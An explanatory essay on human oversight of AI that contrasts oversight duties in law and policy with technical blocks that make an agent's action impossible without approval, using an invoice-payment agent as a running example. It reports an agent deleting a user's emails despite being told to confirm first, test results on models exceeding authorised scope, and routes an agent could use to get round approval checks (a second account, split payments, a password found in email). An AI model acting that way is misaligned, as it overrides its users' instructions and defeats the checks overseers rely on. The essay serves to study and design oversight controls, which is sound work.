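# Human oversight of AI: the difference between requiring approval and making an action impossible without it

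## Requiring approval and making approval necessary

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise what an AI system does and can approve, correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and many firms require it in their own policies. These are rules about how people should behave. Engineers can also build a system so that an action does not take effect until a person has approved it. A firm can have either the rule or this technical control without the other.

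Suppose a firm handles its invoices with an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a payment interface or a database, as well as producing text. The agent reads an invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a transfer of EUR 8,500 to the supplier. The firm wants its finance manager to approve the transfer before the agent sends it.

Approval here means the manager's decision to allow this transfer, for this amount and to this supplier. The effect is the change outside the agent's computation, in this case the bank debiting the firm's account. A transfer still in draft has had no effect. The enforcement point is the component that checks for approval and then carries out or refuses the action. Some of the arrangements below have no enforcement point.

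The amount and the wording of the contrast come from *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026), which distinguishes a "policy requirement" from "technical non-completability", meaning that an act cannot take effect until a required condition holds. The text is an Internet-Draft from September 2026, an individual submission by an independent inventor that is not endorsed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF, anyone can write such a draft, and drafts have no formal status. Das also has patent applications on related designs, listed in *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences* (Das, 2026), which is a reason to treat the drafts' claims of novelty with some care.

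The idea is much older than the phrase. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) quotes a 1981 definition of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A safe-deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's is a mechanical example of the idea.

### Five arrangements for one payment

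The weakest arrangement is a written rule for staff. The firm's handbook requires the finance manager to approve every payment above EUR 5,000. This rule binds employees but not the agent, whose inputs may not include the handbook, and the bank does not know about it. If nobody approves a payment, the agent still submits the transfer and the bank pays the supplier. The firm can then discipline whoever broke the rule, perhaps the employee who connected the agent to the bank without adding an approval step. The rule is still useful, because most employees follow most rules and one who knows this rule may well add the step, but it cannot stop a payment that is already under way.

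The firm can also write the rule into the prompt, the instructions the model receives with its task. The agent then prepares the transfer, asks the manager to approve it and waits. This is a common design. In 2025, for example, OpenAI listed confirmations before the agent finalises a transaction among its safeguards against mistakes by o3 Operator, an agent that acts on websites. But if only the prompt requires confirmation and the agent skips the question, the payment interface still accepts the transfer without approval, as it would under the handbook rule.

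In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting on her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports Yue's explanation that the set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real inbox the agent lost her original instruction and began deleting. Goldman describes it as deleting the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and ran to the computer. Willison (2026), who reposted her account, describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent what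 it is doing while it issues commands to trash old mail. Her instruction existed only as text given to the model, and no control between the agent and the mail account blocked deletions until she approved them.

Developers can measure how reliably an agent keeps within its instructions, and the results vary a great deal by model. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. A gap that large matters to a firm choosing an agent, but the figures are the developer's own and cover one set of test cases. Even a very low failure rate also makes a failure likely over enough payments. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on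 individual steps "becomes chaotic" over a workflow of 20 steps. If the errors are independent, such a workflow finishes without one only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). By the same arithmetic, an agent that fails to ask for approval once in a thousand payments has about a 63% chance of sending at least one unapproved payment in its first thousand.

A soft block is a warning that the requester can dismiss and then proceed. Before passing the transfer on, the firm's payment software checks for an approval. If it finds none, it displays a warning with a button to continue. This check happens outside the model, which is an improvement on the prompt, but whoever is operating the software can press the button without approval, and in this case that is the agent. The warning may make a careful employee stop and call the manager, but whether it stops the agent still depends on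 how the agent behaves.

Whether a block is soft or hard can depend on who faces it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has permission rules that allow a tool, deny it, or require the user's approval first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the surrounding software enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software permits. In the product's Manual mode, a command that needs approval waits for the user's answer. This block is hard for the model, which cannot dismiss the approval request, but soft for the user, who can approve the command, tell the software not to ask about it again, or switch to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

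Das points out that the familiar pattern, in which software displays a recommendation and a person presses "approve", gives strong technical assurance only if execution depends on the press. Suppose the firm's dashboard shows the manager an approve button for each transfer, but the agent also holds a password for the bank's payment interface. The agent ordinarily waits for the manager to press the button, but it can send the payment even if nobody does. The manager cannot tell from the dashboard whether a payment depends on the button.

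A hard block is a refusal that the person or system requesting the action cannot override. The firm agrees with its bank that the finance manager must release any payment above EUR 5,000 from this account, using the manager's own login. When the agent submits such a transfer, the bank holds it, and the money stays in the account unless the manager approves. If the manager is on holiday and has no deputy, a correct invoice goes unpaid and the firm may owe a late fee. When the manager does nothing, a payment can still go out under the handbook rule, the prompt or the warning, but not under the bank's release rule. The firm has to decide whether it would rather risk making a payment it shouldn't or missing one it should make.

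The bank's rule covers only payments that pass through it. An agent that also has a company card number, or access to a second account without the rule, can pay from those without approval. Two transfers of EUR 4,250 would each fall under the limit, so they would avoid the rule unless the bank adds them together. Das concedes that the protection holds only for effects that go through the protected boundary. Software rules have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match the same push written with an option in the middle. It also warns that a rule of this kind is not a security boundary around the program. People can also get around the bank's rule, since an administrator at the firm who can appoint approvers can appoint a friend.

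In the strongest arrangement, the payment needs a signature that only the finance manager can produce. The manager carries a device that holds a secret key and uses it to compute a digital signature from the exact content of the order. The bank verifies the signature with a matching public key. Changing EUR 8,500 to EUR 85,000, or substituting another account number, makes the signature invalid. If the manager does not approve, the bank has no valid payment order to carry out.

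This closes some gaps in the release rule. Under that rule, an agent that found the manager's password in an old email could log in and release the payment. Now it would also need the key to compute the signature. An administrator could not sign without the key either, provided the bank refuses to register a new one on the administrator's word alone. The protection still has limits. A fault in the bank's software, which checks the signature, could let an unsigned order through. A thief could take the device and its PIN. The manager might also sign without reading the order, in which case the approval adds little protection.

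### Logging

Logging records a breach but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the firm's system stores the time, amount, payee and approver of every transfer. If the EUR 8,500 transfer goes through without approval, the log will show an empty approver field, but the supplier will still have the money. Das describes an unauthorised act that happens and takes effect at time T, with an excellent record of it existing one millisecond later.

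Even so, the record can help the firm find out that the approval step failed, see whether it had failed before, and ask the bank to recall the transfer while that is still possible. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A supplier will usually return a mistaken payment, but nobody can recall a customer list that a stranger has already copied. The firm can also combine logging with any of the five arrangements. With a hard block, the log shows which payments the agent attempted and the bank refused, and a cluster of refusals is a good reason to examine the agent.

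Firms sometimes combine a log with a delay, so that the manager can cancel any payment during the afternoon before the bank executes it in the evening. This lets the manager prevent a payment, but it does not make approval necessary, because every payment goes through if the manager never opens the list.

### The duty and the block

An oversight duty is a legal or policy obligation that a person approve, supervise or be able to stop what an AI system does. People can break this duty by ignoring it. When the EUR 8,500 goes out unapproved, the duty still applies, and the firm can use it to decide who answers for the payment. A block, by contrast, stops the system from acting without approval, so an unapproved action can happen only if the block fails, through a fault or a route it doesn't cover, or if somebody with the necessary power lifts it.

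Showing that a firm obtained the required approvals takes different evidence from showing that payments are impossible without them. To check the first, an auditor compares past payments with past approvals. If a thousand payments all have matching approvals, the staff and the agent followed the procedure every time. But the records don't show whether the bank would have refused an unapproved payment, because it never received one. To find out, someone has to submit one and see whether the bank refuses it, then check which other routes lead to the money and who can change the settings.

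A duty can also cover cases that a block cannot. A manager can follow an instruction to look closely at any payment that seems odd, but the bank cannot enforce it until someone defines "odd" as a condition that software can test, such as a payee the firm has never paid before. Das accepts this limit. The proposed mechanism starts only after a responsible authority has decided what the requirement is and someone has put it into machine-readable form. It does not determine whether the human oversight is legally sufficient.

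Manheim and Homewood draw a similar distinction between "control", which covers operational measures that work before or during an AI system's operation, and "oversight", which covers policy and governance or review after the fact. They argue that oversight meant to prevent a failure always needs some form of control. This is true of the handbook rule, which stops a payment only if a person or a mechanism acts on it. But their "control" is broader than a block, because it includes a system prompt that keeps a model from producing unacceptable output. A prompt can leave the action possible, as happened with Yue's inbox.

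Lecture slides from UT Austin on permissions for programming agents come closer, with two questions that a user should settle separately: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" The answer to the first is a set of limits that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. The answer to the second is a list of actions that pause for a human decision. In the prompt arrangement, the firm has settled only the second question, and the agent still has access to the money throughout. The required signature combines the two, because the agent cannot complete the transfer until the manager signs.

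## What laws and policies on human oversight require

The handbook rule about payments above EUR 5,000 is a small oversight duty with the same parts as a large one. It requires employees to get the finance manager's approval before sending such a payment, and an employee who sends one without approval breaches the rule. Somebody then has to notice the breach, perhaps an accountant at the end of the month, and the firm has to respond, perhaps with a warning. If the accountant never compares payments with approvals, staff can ignore the rule for years without consequence.

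Laws and official policies often lack one or more of these parts. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. It notes that a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works, and that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than binding law without penalizing those who ignore it. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and sets no penalties for private firms.

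### California's rule on dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947, a law on automated dismissals known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law concerns automated decision systems, meaning software that assists or replaces human judgement by issuing a score, classification or recommendation, and that materially affects people.

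The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to "rely solely" on such a system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other material such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use the output for the decision if this reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer opens the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot discipline the employee on the basis of the flag.

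The employer owes this duty, and the definition of employer includes public bodies and labour contractors. The statute places no duty on the company that sold the software. A breach depends on how the employer reached the decision, so two employers could dismiss workers for the same absences and only the one that skipped the check would have broken the law.

This makes a breach hard to see from outside, so the legislature gives the employee some of the evidence. An employer that relied primarily on the system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision, and state that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data that the system used, and the employer may not retaliate. In a legal proceeding, once somebody shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely on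 the system primarily or that it followed the rules. These provisions help most against careless employers, because one that deliberately skips the check can skip the notice too, and the employee may then never learn that software was involved.

The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief to preserve the status quo. Public prosecutors can also bring cases. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large employer, although a court action can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages themselves, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, but legislators removed that provision.

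The statute does not require the employer's personnel software to block a dismissal that nobody has corroborated, so a manager who accepts the system's recommendation without checking it can still dismiss someone immediately.

### Three kinds of duty

Oversight duties differ most in what they require. California's law imposes a decision duty, which requires a person to make or confirm the decision. A supervision duty requires somebody to build and staff the system so that a person can watch and stop it. A refusal duty requires the system to refuse to act until some condition is met.

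For the EUR 8,500 transfer, a decision duty would require the finance manager to decide on this payment. A supervision duty would require the manager to be able to see and halt it. A refusal duty would require the bank to hold the money until the manager released it. Only the refusal duty requires a hard block, though a firm may decide that a hard block is the easiest way to meet one of the others.

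### Decision duties and the GDPR

Europe's best-known rule on human involvement in decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a person to be involved at some point in the decision.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test for a person's role in a decision. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them, which they compare to a switch. Under this test, someone whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop even if the signing is routine. Someone who watches and could object, but whose agreement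 the process does not need, is on the loop.

They argue that the wording of Article 22 requires a person to approve the decision but sets no standard for how well that person reviews it. On that reading, an employee who approves every automated output without looking at it would satisfy the article. A court could still hold that a decision approved this way is solely automated, but the wording gives a firm that wants to comply cheaply an obvious way to try.

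It can also be hard to say where in a process the decision happens. In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision. Suppose a credit agency computes a score and a bank clerk refuses a loan after seeing it. If the score counts as the decision, it was made without human involvement before the clerk saw it, even though the bank might say that the clerk decided. A firm therefore cannot be sure that adding an approver at the last step satisfies Article 22. Baum and Laux leave open whether any particular score, ranking or recommendation legally counts as a decision.

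Their definition of a gate is also stricter than a decision duty, because it requires that no decision could take effect without the person. The firm whose agent holds its own password for the bank has no gate, even if the manager has approved every transfer so far. But the firm would still have complied with a law that required only that a person decide on each payment.

### Supervision duties and the AI Act

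The EU's AI Act takes the second approach. Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that high-risk AI systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service, must design it this way. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the job under Article 26(2), according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide from the vendor Compliance Kit. A firm that builds a system for its own staff can have both duties.

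According to the Commission's non-binding summary of Article 14(3), oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and they include "built-in safeguards and deployer-implemented controls". So the provider can build some measures into the product and leave others to the customer.

Article 14(4), as reprinted by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy in Dresden, says the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The overseer must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. According to the Commission's summary, overseers must also be able to monitor and interpret the system and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

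These are all abilities, and none of them requires the overseer to approve an output before it takes effect. Recital 73, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, confirms this. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it states that the system should help the overseer make informed decisions "if, when and how to intervene". An overseer who watches closely, finds nothing wrong and does nothing has done the job. Baum and Laux also conclude from their causal test that ordinary decisions can go ahead without the overseer, who can still intervene.

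There are practical reasons to write the duty this way. In a warehouse, for example, robots may navigate and pick items on their own while an operator watches a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong. If the operator had to approve every pick, the warehouse would slow to the operator's pace. An autonomous car brakes in an emergency faster than any person can react, so no one could approve or veto the braking in time. A person can still set the braking thresholds beforehand and revise them after reviewing how the car behaved.

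Article 14 of the EU AI Act is compatible both with requiring a human's approval and with giving a human only the chance to veto. Under a veto, silence counts as consent. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts, even if the human is asleep.

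Baum and Laux think that Article 14 of the EU AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a prepared overseer with a working stop switch can do more than someone who approves everything. This is plausible if the overseer is in fact prepared, but it compares supervision done well with approval done badly. A bored supervisor who no longer looks at the dashboard protects nobody, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that watching a process can be harder than taking part in it.

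They also go further than the Act by defining oversight as a switch. They aim for a general taxonomy and say they are not explaining the Act's own terms. A provider could comply with much of Article 14(4) by holding each output until a trained person accepts or rejects it. The Act therefore allows oversight through approval of every action but does not generally require it.

A breach of Article 14 is harder to identify than a missing approval, because an auditor can count dismissals that no reviewer checked but has no similar way to measure whether oversight works "effectively". Baum and Laux say it is difficult to decide how much risk reduction is enough, since there is no settled measure of "safe enough" and the result depends on the technology, the people and the setting. Enforcement is also complicated. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the AI Office, the Commission and national institutions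 share it, and that the Act depends on technical standards still to be completed.

None of this yet binds providers of high-risk systems. The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an alert from the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays supplier invoices does not obviously belong in any of these fields, so the firm with the EUR 8,500 transfer may never owe the Article 14 duty.

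### The US Defense Department

American military policy requires humans to make some decisions and to supervise some systems, and it often describes these duties in terms of a "loop." *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2024 White House framework that prohibits agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In 2021 the Defense Department said that its rules of engagement for small unmanned aircraft systems still required a human in the loop. By 2024 Craig Martell, then the department's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

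DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to stop using the phrase "human in the loop", partly because its meaning depends on which process the loop covers. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, since the driver sets the speed and steers, but is only monitoring when the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The phrase also sets no minimum for how much the human must contribute. He wants the department to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard for AI in targeting, and he thinks it already applies such a standard in a disjointed form.

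An engineer who reads that a drone must have a human in the loop still does not know whether the human has to approve the mission, the target or the shot. Each kind of approval would need a check at a different point in the software.

Even when a policy is clear, someone needs to verify that the engineers have carried it out. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the department's rules for acquiring software give its program offices enough guidance on AI. They invented a program for a system that combines imagery, radar and intelligence reports and recommends targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning steps the rules prescribe, and did the same for an ordinary flight-planning tool. At each step they judged whether the guidance was explicit, partial or absent.

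The guidance only partly covered human oversight of the targeting system. The department has published ethical principles and a responsible-AI strategy that cover accountability and human override. But DoDI 5000.87, the instruction that governs the software pathway, has "no fixed mechanism" for verifying that meaningful oversight is technically enabled before a program moves from planning to execution. The program manager is subject to the policy, but the pathway does not require an oversight plan or a dedicated review. A program could therefore enter development without anyone checking whether the operator will be able to disengage the system. The department's supplementary guidance covered testing better, with fairly direct instructions for evaluating an AI system.

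Lugo and Davis acknowledge the limits of their finding, which concerns documents. One of them, who has worked in defence acquisition, made the primary coding judgements alone, and both scenarios are fictional. Real program offices may check for an override on their own initiative, but that depends on someone there thinking of it. To change this, Lugo and Davis propose a pathway for AI programs in which oversight is mandatory content.

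### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) of the AI Act is harder to classify. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list. The text reprinted by the law firm activeMind.legal requires that "no action or decision is taken by the deployer" on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

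Suppose a stadium uses such a system to spot banned fans, and an alert reaches a guard at the gate. The stadium may not turn the visitor away until two people have each checked and confirmed the match. This rule of "no action unless confirmed" places a duty on the stadium, but it doesn't make the action impossible, because no software can prevent a guard from stepping into somebody's path. A guard who has seen the alert could turn the visitor away before anyone checks the match, which would put the stadium in breach.

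The paragraph does begin with the system, though, by requiring that the measures under Article 14(3) "ensure" the two-person check. A provider could read this as an instruction to build a block, for instance by withholding the alert from the guard until two reviewers have confirmed the match under separate logins. Article 14(3) also allows controls that the deployer implements, so the provider could instead give the stadium a written procedure. The word "ensure" favours the first reading, since a written procedure does little to guarantee the check, but the reference to Article 14(3) makes the second possible. There is no enforcement practice to settle the question before the paragraph applies in December 2027.

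Even if a stadium's system blocked any action until two people had checked a match, the safeguard would be fairly modest. Under Recital 73, the two people can come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The check is also not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

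### Refusal duties

Some rules outside AI come closer to making an action impossible without approval. EU payment rules require providers to authenticate the payer before many electronic payments, and workplace safety rules require employers to lock off a machine's power during certain repairs.

A law that requires an action to be impossible without approval moves the duty to whoever runs the system that enforces it. If a legislature required banks to block every business payment above EUR 5,000 until a second person released it, a bank would be in breach as soon as its systems accepted unreleased payments, even if no customer had yet sent one. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by submitting a test payment, which is much easier than deciding whether oversight is effective.

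When a legislature requires a system to refuse unapproved actions, it can set only conditions that software can check, such as approval by a second registered person. Such a requirement can therefore ensure more reliably than a duty to supervise that someone approves the action, but it does less to ensure the quality of the approval.

The requirement is also still a duty that the bank can break, for instance by building the check into its website and later launching a mobile app without it. A legislature that wants the block in place when the app launches has to require somebody to test it before then. Lugo and Davis found that this step was missing from the Pentagon's software pathway.

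### Two hiring firms

Employment is among the AI Act's high-risk fields, so a hiring tool shows how much Article 14's requirements can differ from a hard block. Two hypothetical firms in 2028 have each built a tool that sorts job applications and prepares rejection letters for the firm's own recruiters.

In the first firm, rejection letters go out every evening unless a recruiter stops them. The recruiters are properly trained, can see why the tool ranked each applicant as it did, can reverse any result without asking permission, and can halt the whole system. One evening, a letter goes out that no recruiter has opened. The firm may well comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, since the recruiters could understand, override and stop the system. But if its handbook says that a recruiter must approve every rejection, the firm has broken its own rule. The letter may also be a problem under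 Article 22 of the GDPR, if the rejection counts as a decision based solely on automated processing.

The second firm's mail server blocks any rejection letter that lacks a recruiter's digital signature. But the recruiters see only a name and a score out of 100. Nobody has told them what the score measures, and they need a manager's permission to depart from it. They can stop a single letter by withholding their signature, but they cannot pause the tool, which continues to rank applicants. Despite this hard block, the firm probably fails Article 14, because its recruiters cannot interpret the output or interrupt the system. It probably also fails Article 26, because they have neither the training nor the authority to oversee it. The firm could fix this without changing the signature check, by improving the screen, adding a stop control, training the recruiters and letting them overrule the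 score.

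## What makes an action impossible to complete without approval

The second hiring firm's mail server blocks any rejection letter without a recruiter's signature, whatever the firm's handbook says. An engineer building such a block needs a more exact statement of what it guarantees. In every possible run of the system, an action, such as the EUR 8,500 transfer, takes effect only if an authorised person has already approved that same action and the approval is still unexpired and unused.

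A run is one complete sequence of events, such as a day's approvals and transfers. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all runs the system can produce, and $P$ the set of people with authority to approve. Each approval $k$ has an approver $p_k$, an action $a_k$ and a time $s_k$, and it expires after a period $L$. In symbols, the property is

$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma,\ \forall a,\ \forall t:\quad \mathrm{Effect}_\sigma(a,t)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists k \text{ in } \sigma:\ a_k = a,\ \ p_k \in P,\ \ s_k < t \le s_k + L,\ \ \neg\,\mathrm{Used}_\sigma(k,t)$$

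Here $\mathrm{Effect}_\sigma(a,t)$ means that action $a$ takes effect at time $t$ in run $\sigma$, and $\mathrm{Used}_\sigma(k,t)$ means that an effect before $t$ has used up approval $k$.

The set $\Sigma$ includes runs that have never happened, such as one in which the agent malfunctions, so past payments alone cannot show that the property holds.

Whether $a_k = a$ holds depends on how the firm describes an action. If the description contains only the amount and the payee, an approval for September's invoice also fits an October invoice with the same amount and payee. Adding the invoice number distinguishes the two. Payment systems differ in how many such details an approval covers.

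The property requires an approval for every payment, but it doesn't guarantee that an approved payment goes through, so a bank that refused every payment would still satisfy it.

### Four runs of one payment

Suppose the bank's enforcement point applies this rule to the transfer. It receives approvals from the manager's login and transfer requests from the agent.

| Run | What happens at the firm | What the enforcement point receives | Result |
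|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, then paid | The manager reads the invoice and approves at 10:00. The agent submits the transfer at 10:05. | Approval 10:00, transfer 10:05 | Pays |
| No approval | The agent submits the transfer at 10:05. | Transfer 10:05 | Refuses |
| Approved once, submitted twice | The manager reads the invoice and approves at 10:00. The agent submits the transfer at 10:05 and again at 10:06. | Approval 10:00, transfer 10:05, transfer 10:06 | Pays once, refuses the repeat |
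| Approved unread | The manager approves at 10:00 without opening the invoice. The agent submits the transfer at 10:05. | Approval 10:00, transfer 10:05 | Pays |

An agent may innocently submit a transfer twice, for example because the bank's confirmation was lost. The enforcement point refuses the repeat because the first payment used up the approval. To do this reliably, it must mark the approval as used and make the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both pass the check before it marks the approval as used. Das specifies such a step but accepts that it is harder to achieve when the effect happens on a remote system.

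The enforcement point receives the same input whether the manager approves after reading carefully or without reading at all. Because the software applies a fixed rule to that input, the bank has to pay in both cases or refuse in both.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a software monitor can enforce. The monitor follows a system's steps as they happen and halts the system when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. A monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

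Schneider derives three conditions from this. A monitor must be able to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others. Once a run has broken the rule, no later event can repair it, because the system might stop before that event occurs. And every violation must show after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which in this technical sense means rules that some "bad thing" never happens. If $\Gamma$ is the set of runs that comply with the rule and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of run $\sigma$, then $\Gamma$ is a safety property when

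$$\sigma \notin \Gamma\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

In words, every run that breaks the rule has an opening stretch that no continuation $\tau$ can put right.

"Approval comes first" is a rule of this type. The bad thing is a payment without a valid approval, and it happens at a definite step. If the bank pays at 10:05 and the manager approves at 10:10, the firm may accept the late approval, but the run has still broken the rule. Basin and colleagues (2012) give access rules that depend on a system's history as an example of what monitors can enforce, and a rule that requires an earlier approval depends on history in this way.

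Schneider also shows how to build the monitor as a simple machine that changes state with each step. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in a state that allows both reading and sending. When the program reads a file, the machine moves to a second state, which has no permitted move for sending. For the payment, the machine's state is a list of unused approvals. Each approval from the manager adds an entry. A transfer that matches an unexpired entry goes through and removes that entry. The machine has no permitted move for any other transfer, so the bank refuses it.

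The rule "every harmful process is eventually stopped" falls outside this class. It is a liveness property, a rule that some good thing happens sooner or later. A monitor can never find that the rule has been broken, because however long a harmful process has been running, somebody might still stop it in the next minute. An overseer's duty to stop a system that is going wrong is also a liveness property if it sets no deadline.

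A firm can replace such a rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce, such as a ten-minute limit on every process. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original, but may forbid acceptable runs. The ten-minute limit stops the harmful processes, but it also stops a payroll run that needs twenty minutes. Letting a person renew a process would allow the payroll run to finish, but somebody could then renew a harmful process too.

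A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can prevent the step that would break it. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment, but no monitor can enforce it, since none can stop time from passing. Similarly, the bank can block an unapproved payment by refusing it, but it cannot prevent a late payment that way.

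The condition "the review was careful" fails for a different reason. A manager who approves an invoice without reading it does so at a definite moment, but the enforcement point receives no signal that this happened. The bank could require the manager to open the invoice first, because software can register that a file was opened, but the software still couldn't register whether the manager read it.

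Better recording would not establish whether the manager reviewed an invoice carefully. A careful reviewer is one who would have refused a wrong invoice. If today's invoice is correct and the manager approves it, whether the manager was careful depends on what they would have done with a different invoice, in a run that did not take place. Schneider finds the same obstacle in rules about information flow, because a single run cannot settle whether one value depends on another. Mixing wrong invoices with correct ones and comparing the manager's responses would be a useful test, but the bank could not perform it at the moment of payment.

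### Four conditions on the design

Schneider's results assume that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the system cannot interfere with the monitor. Much earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, had tried to spell out how to achieve this on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a legitimate user who writes a program that takes control of the machine. An AI agent that can write and run code is in a similar position, even if nobody intends any harm.

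Anderson proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the requesting program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely, and the system must always invoke it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned similar ideas into general design principles. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which is meant to create an opportunity for human judgement. A manager who approves a request without reading it has that opportunity but doesn't use it.

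For the EUR 8,500 transfer, these two works and Schneider's assumptions lead to four conditions.

**The enforcement point checks every way of producing the effect.** *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls this principle complete mediation and applies it to every access to every object. It is hard to satisfy. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, some of them "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. For the firm, "pay" has to include ordinary transfers, standing orders, card payments and refunds.

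Anderson describes a commercial system that failed this condition, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction turned off. A user who could misuse the operating system could therefore get around the hardware restriction.

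**Refusal is the default.** The system should list the actions it permits and refuse everything else. A list of forbidden actions, such as the Claude Code rule against "git push" commands, misses any variant that nobody thought to include. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

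The default also has to cover uncertain cases. Under Das's proposal, the system refuses an action if the policy is missing, the authorisation has expired or the destination is unknown. This gives an attacker a reason to overload the approval service, hoping staff will switch off the check to get payments moving again. Das considers this attack but still requires refusal, and proposes spare capacity as the remedy. A firm that adopts the rule should decide in advance how it will pay urgent bills while the service is down.

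**The agent can neither alter the check nor produce the approval.** If the agent can write to the database that holds the bank's list of approvals, it can add an entry itself. Saltzer and Schroeder show that an inspector who wants to know whether a user can ever read a file has to examine the user's current permissions, then whether the user can change them, then whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. An inspector should ask the same questions about the agent and about any administrator who can lift the block.

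Preventing the agent from producing an approval depends partly on correctly identifying who gave it. An agent that can read the manager's email might find a password or one-time code there and use it to send the enforcement point a valid approval that no person gave. Anderson's reference monitor does not protect against this, because the concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users.

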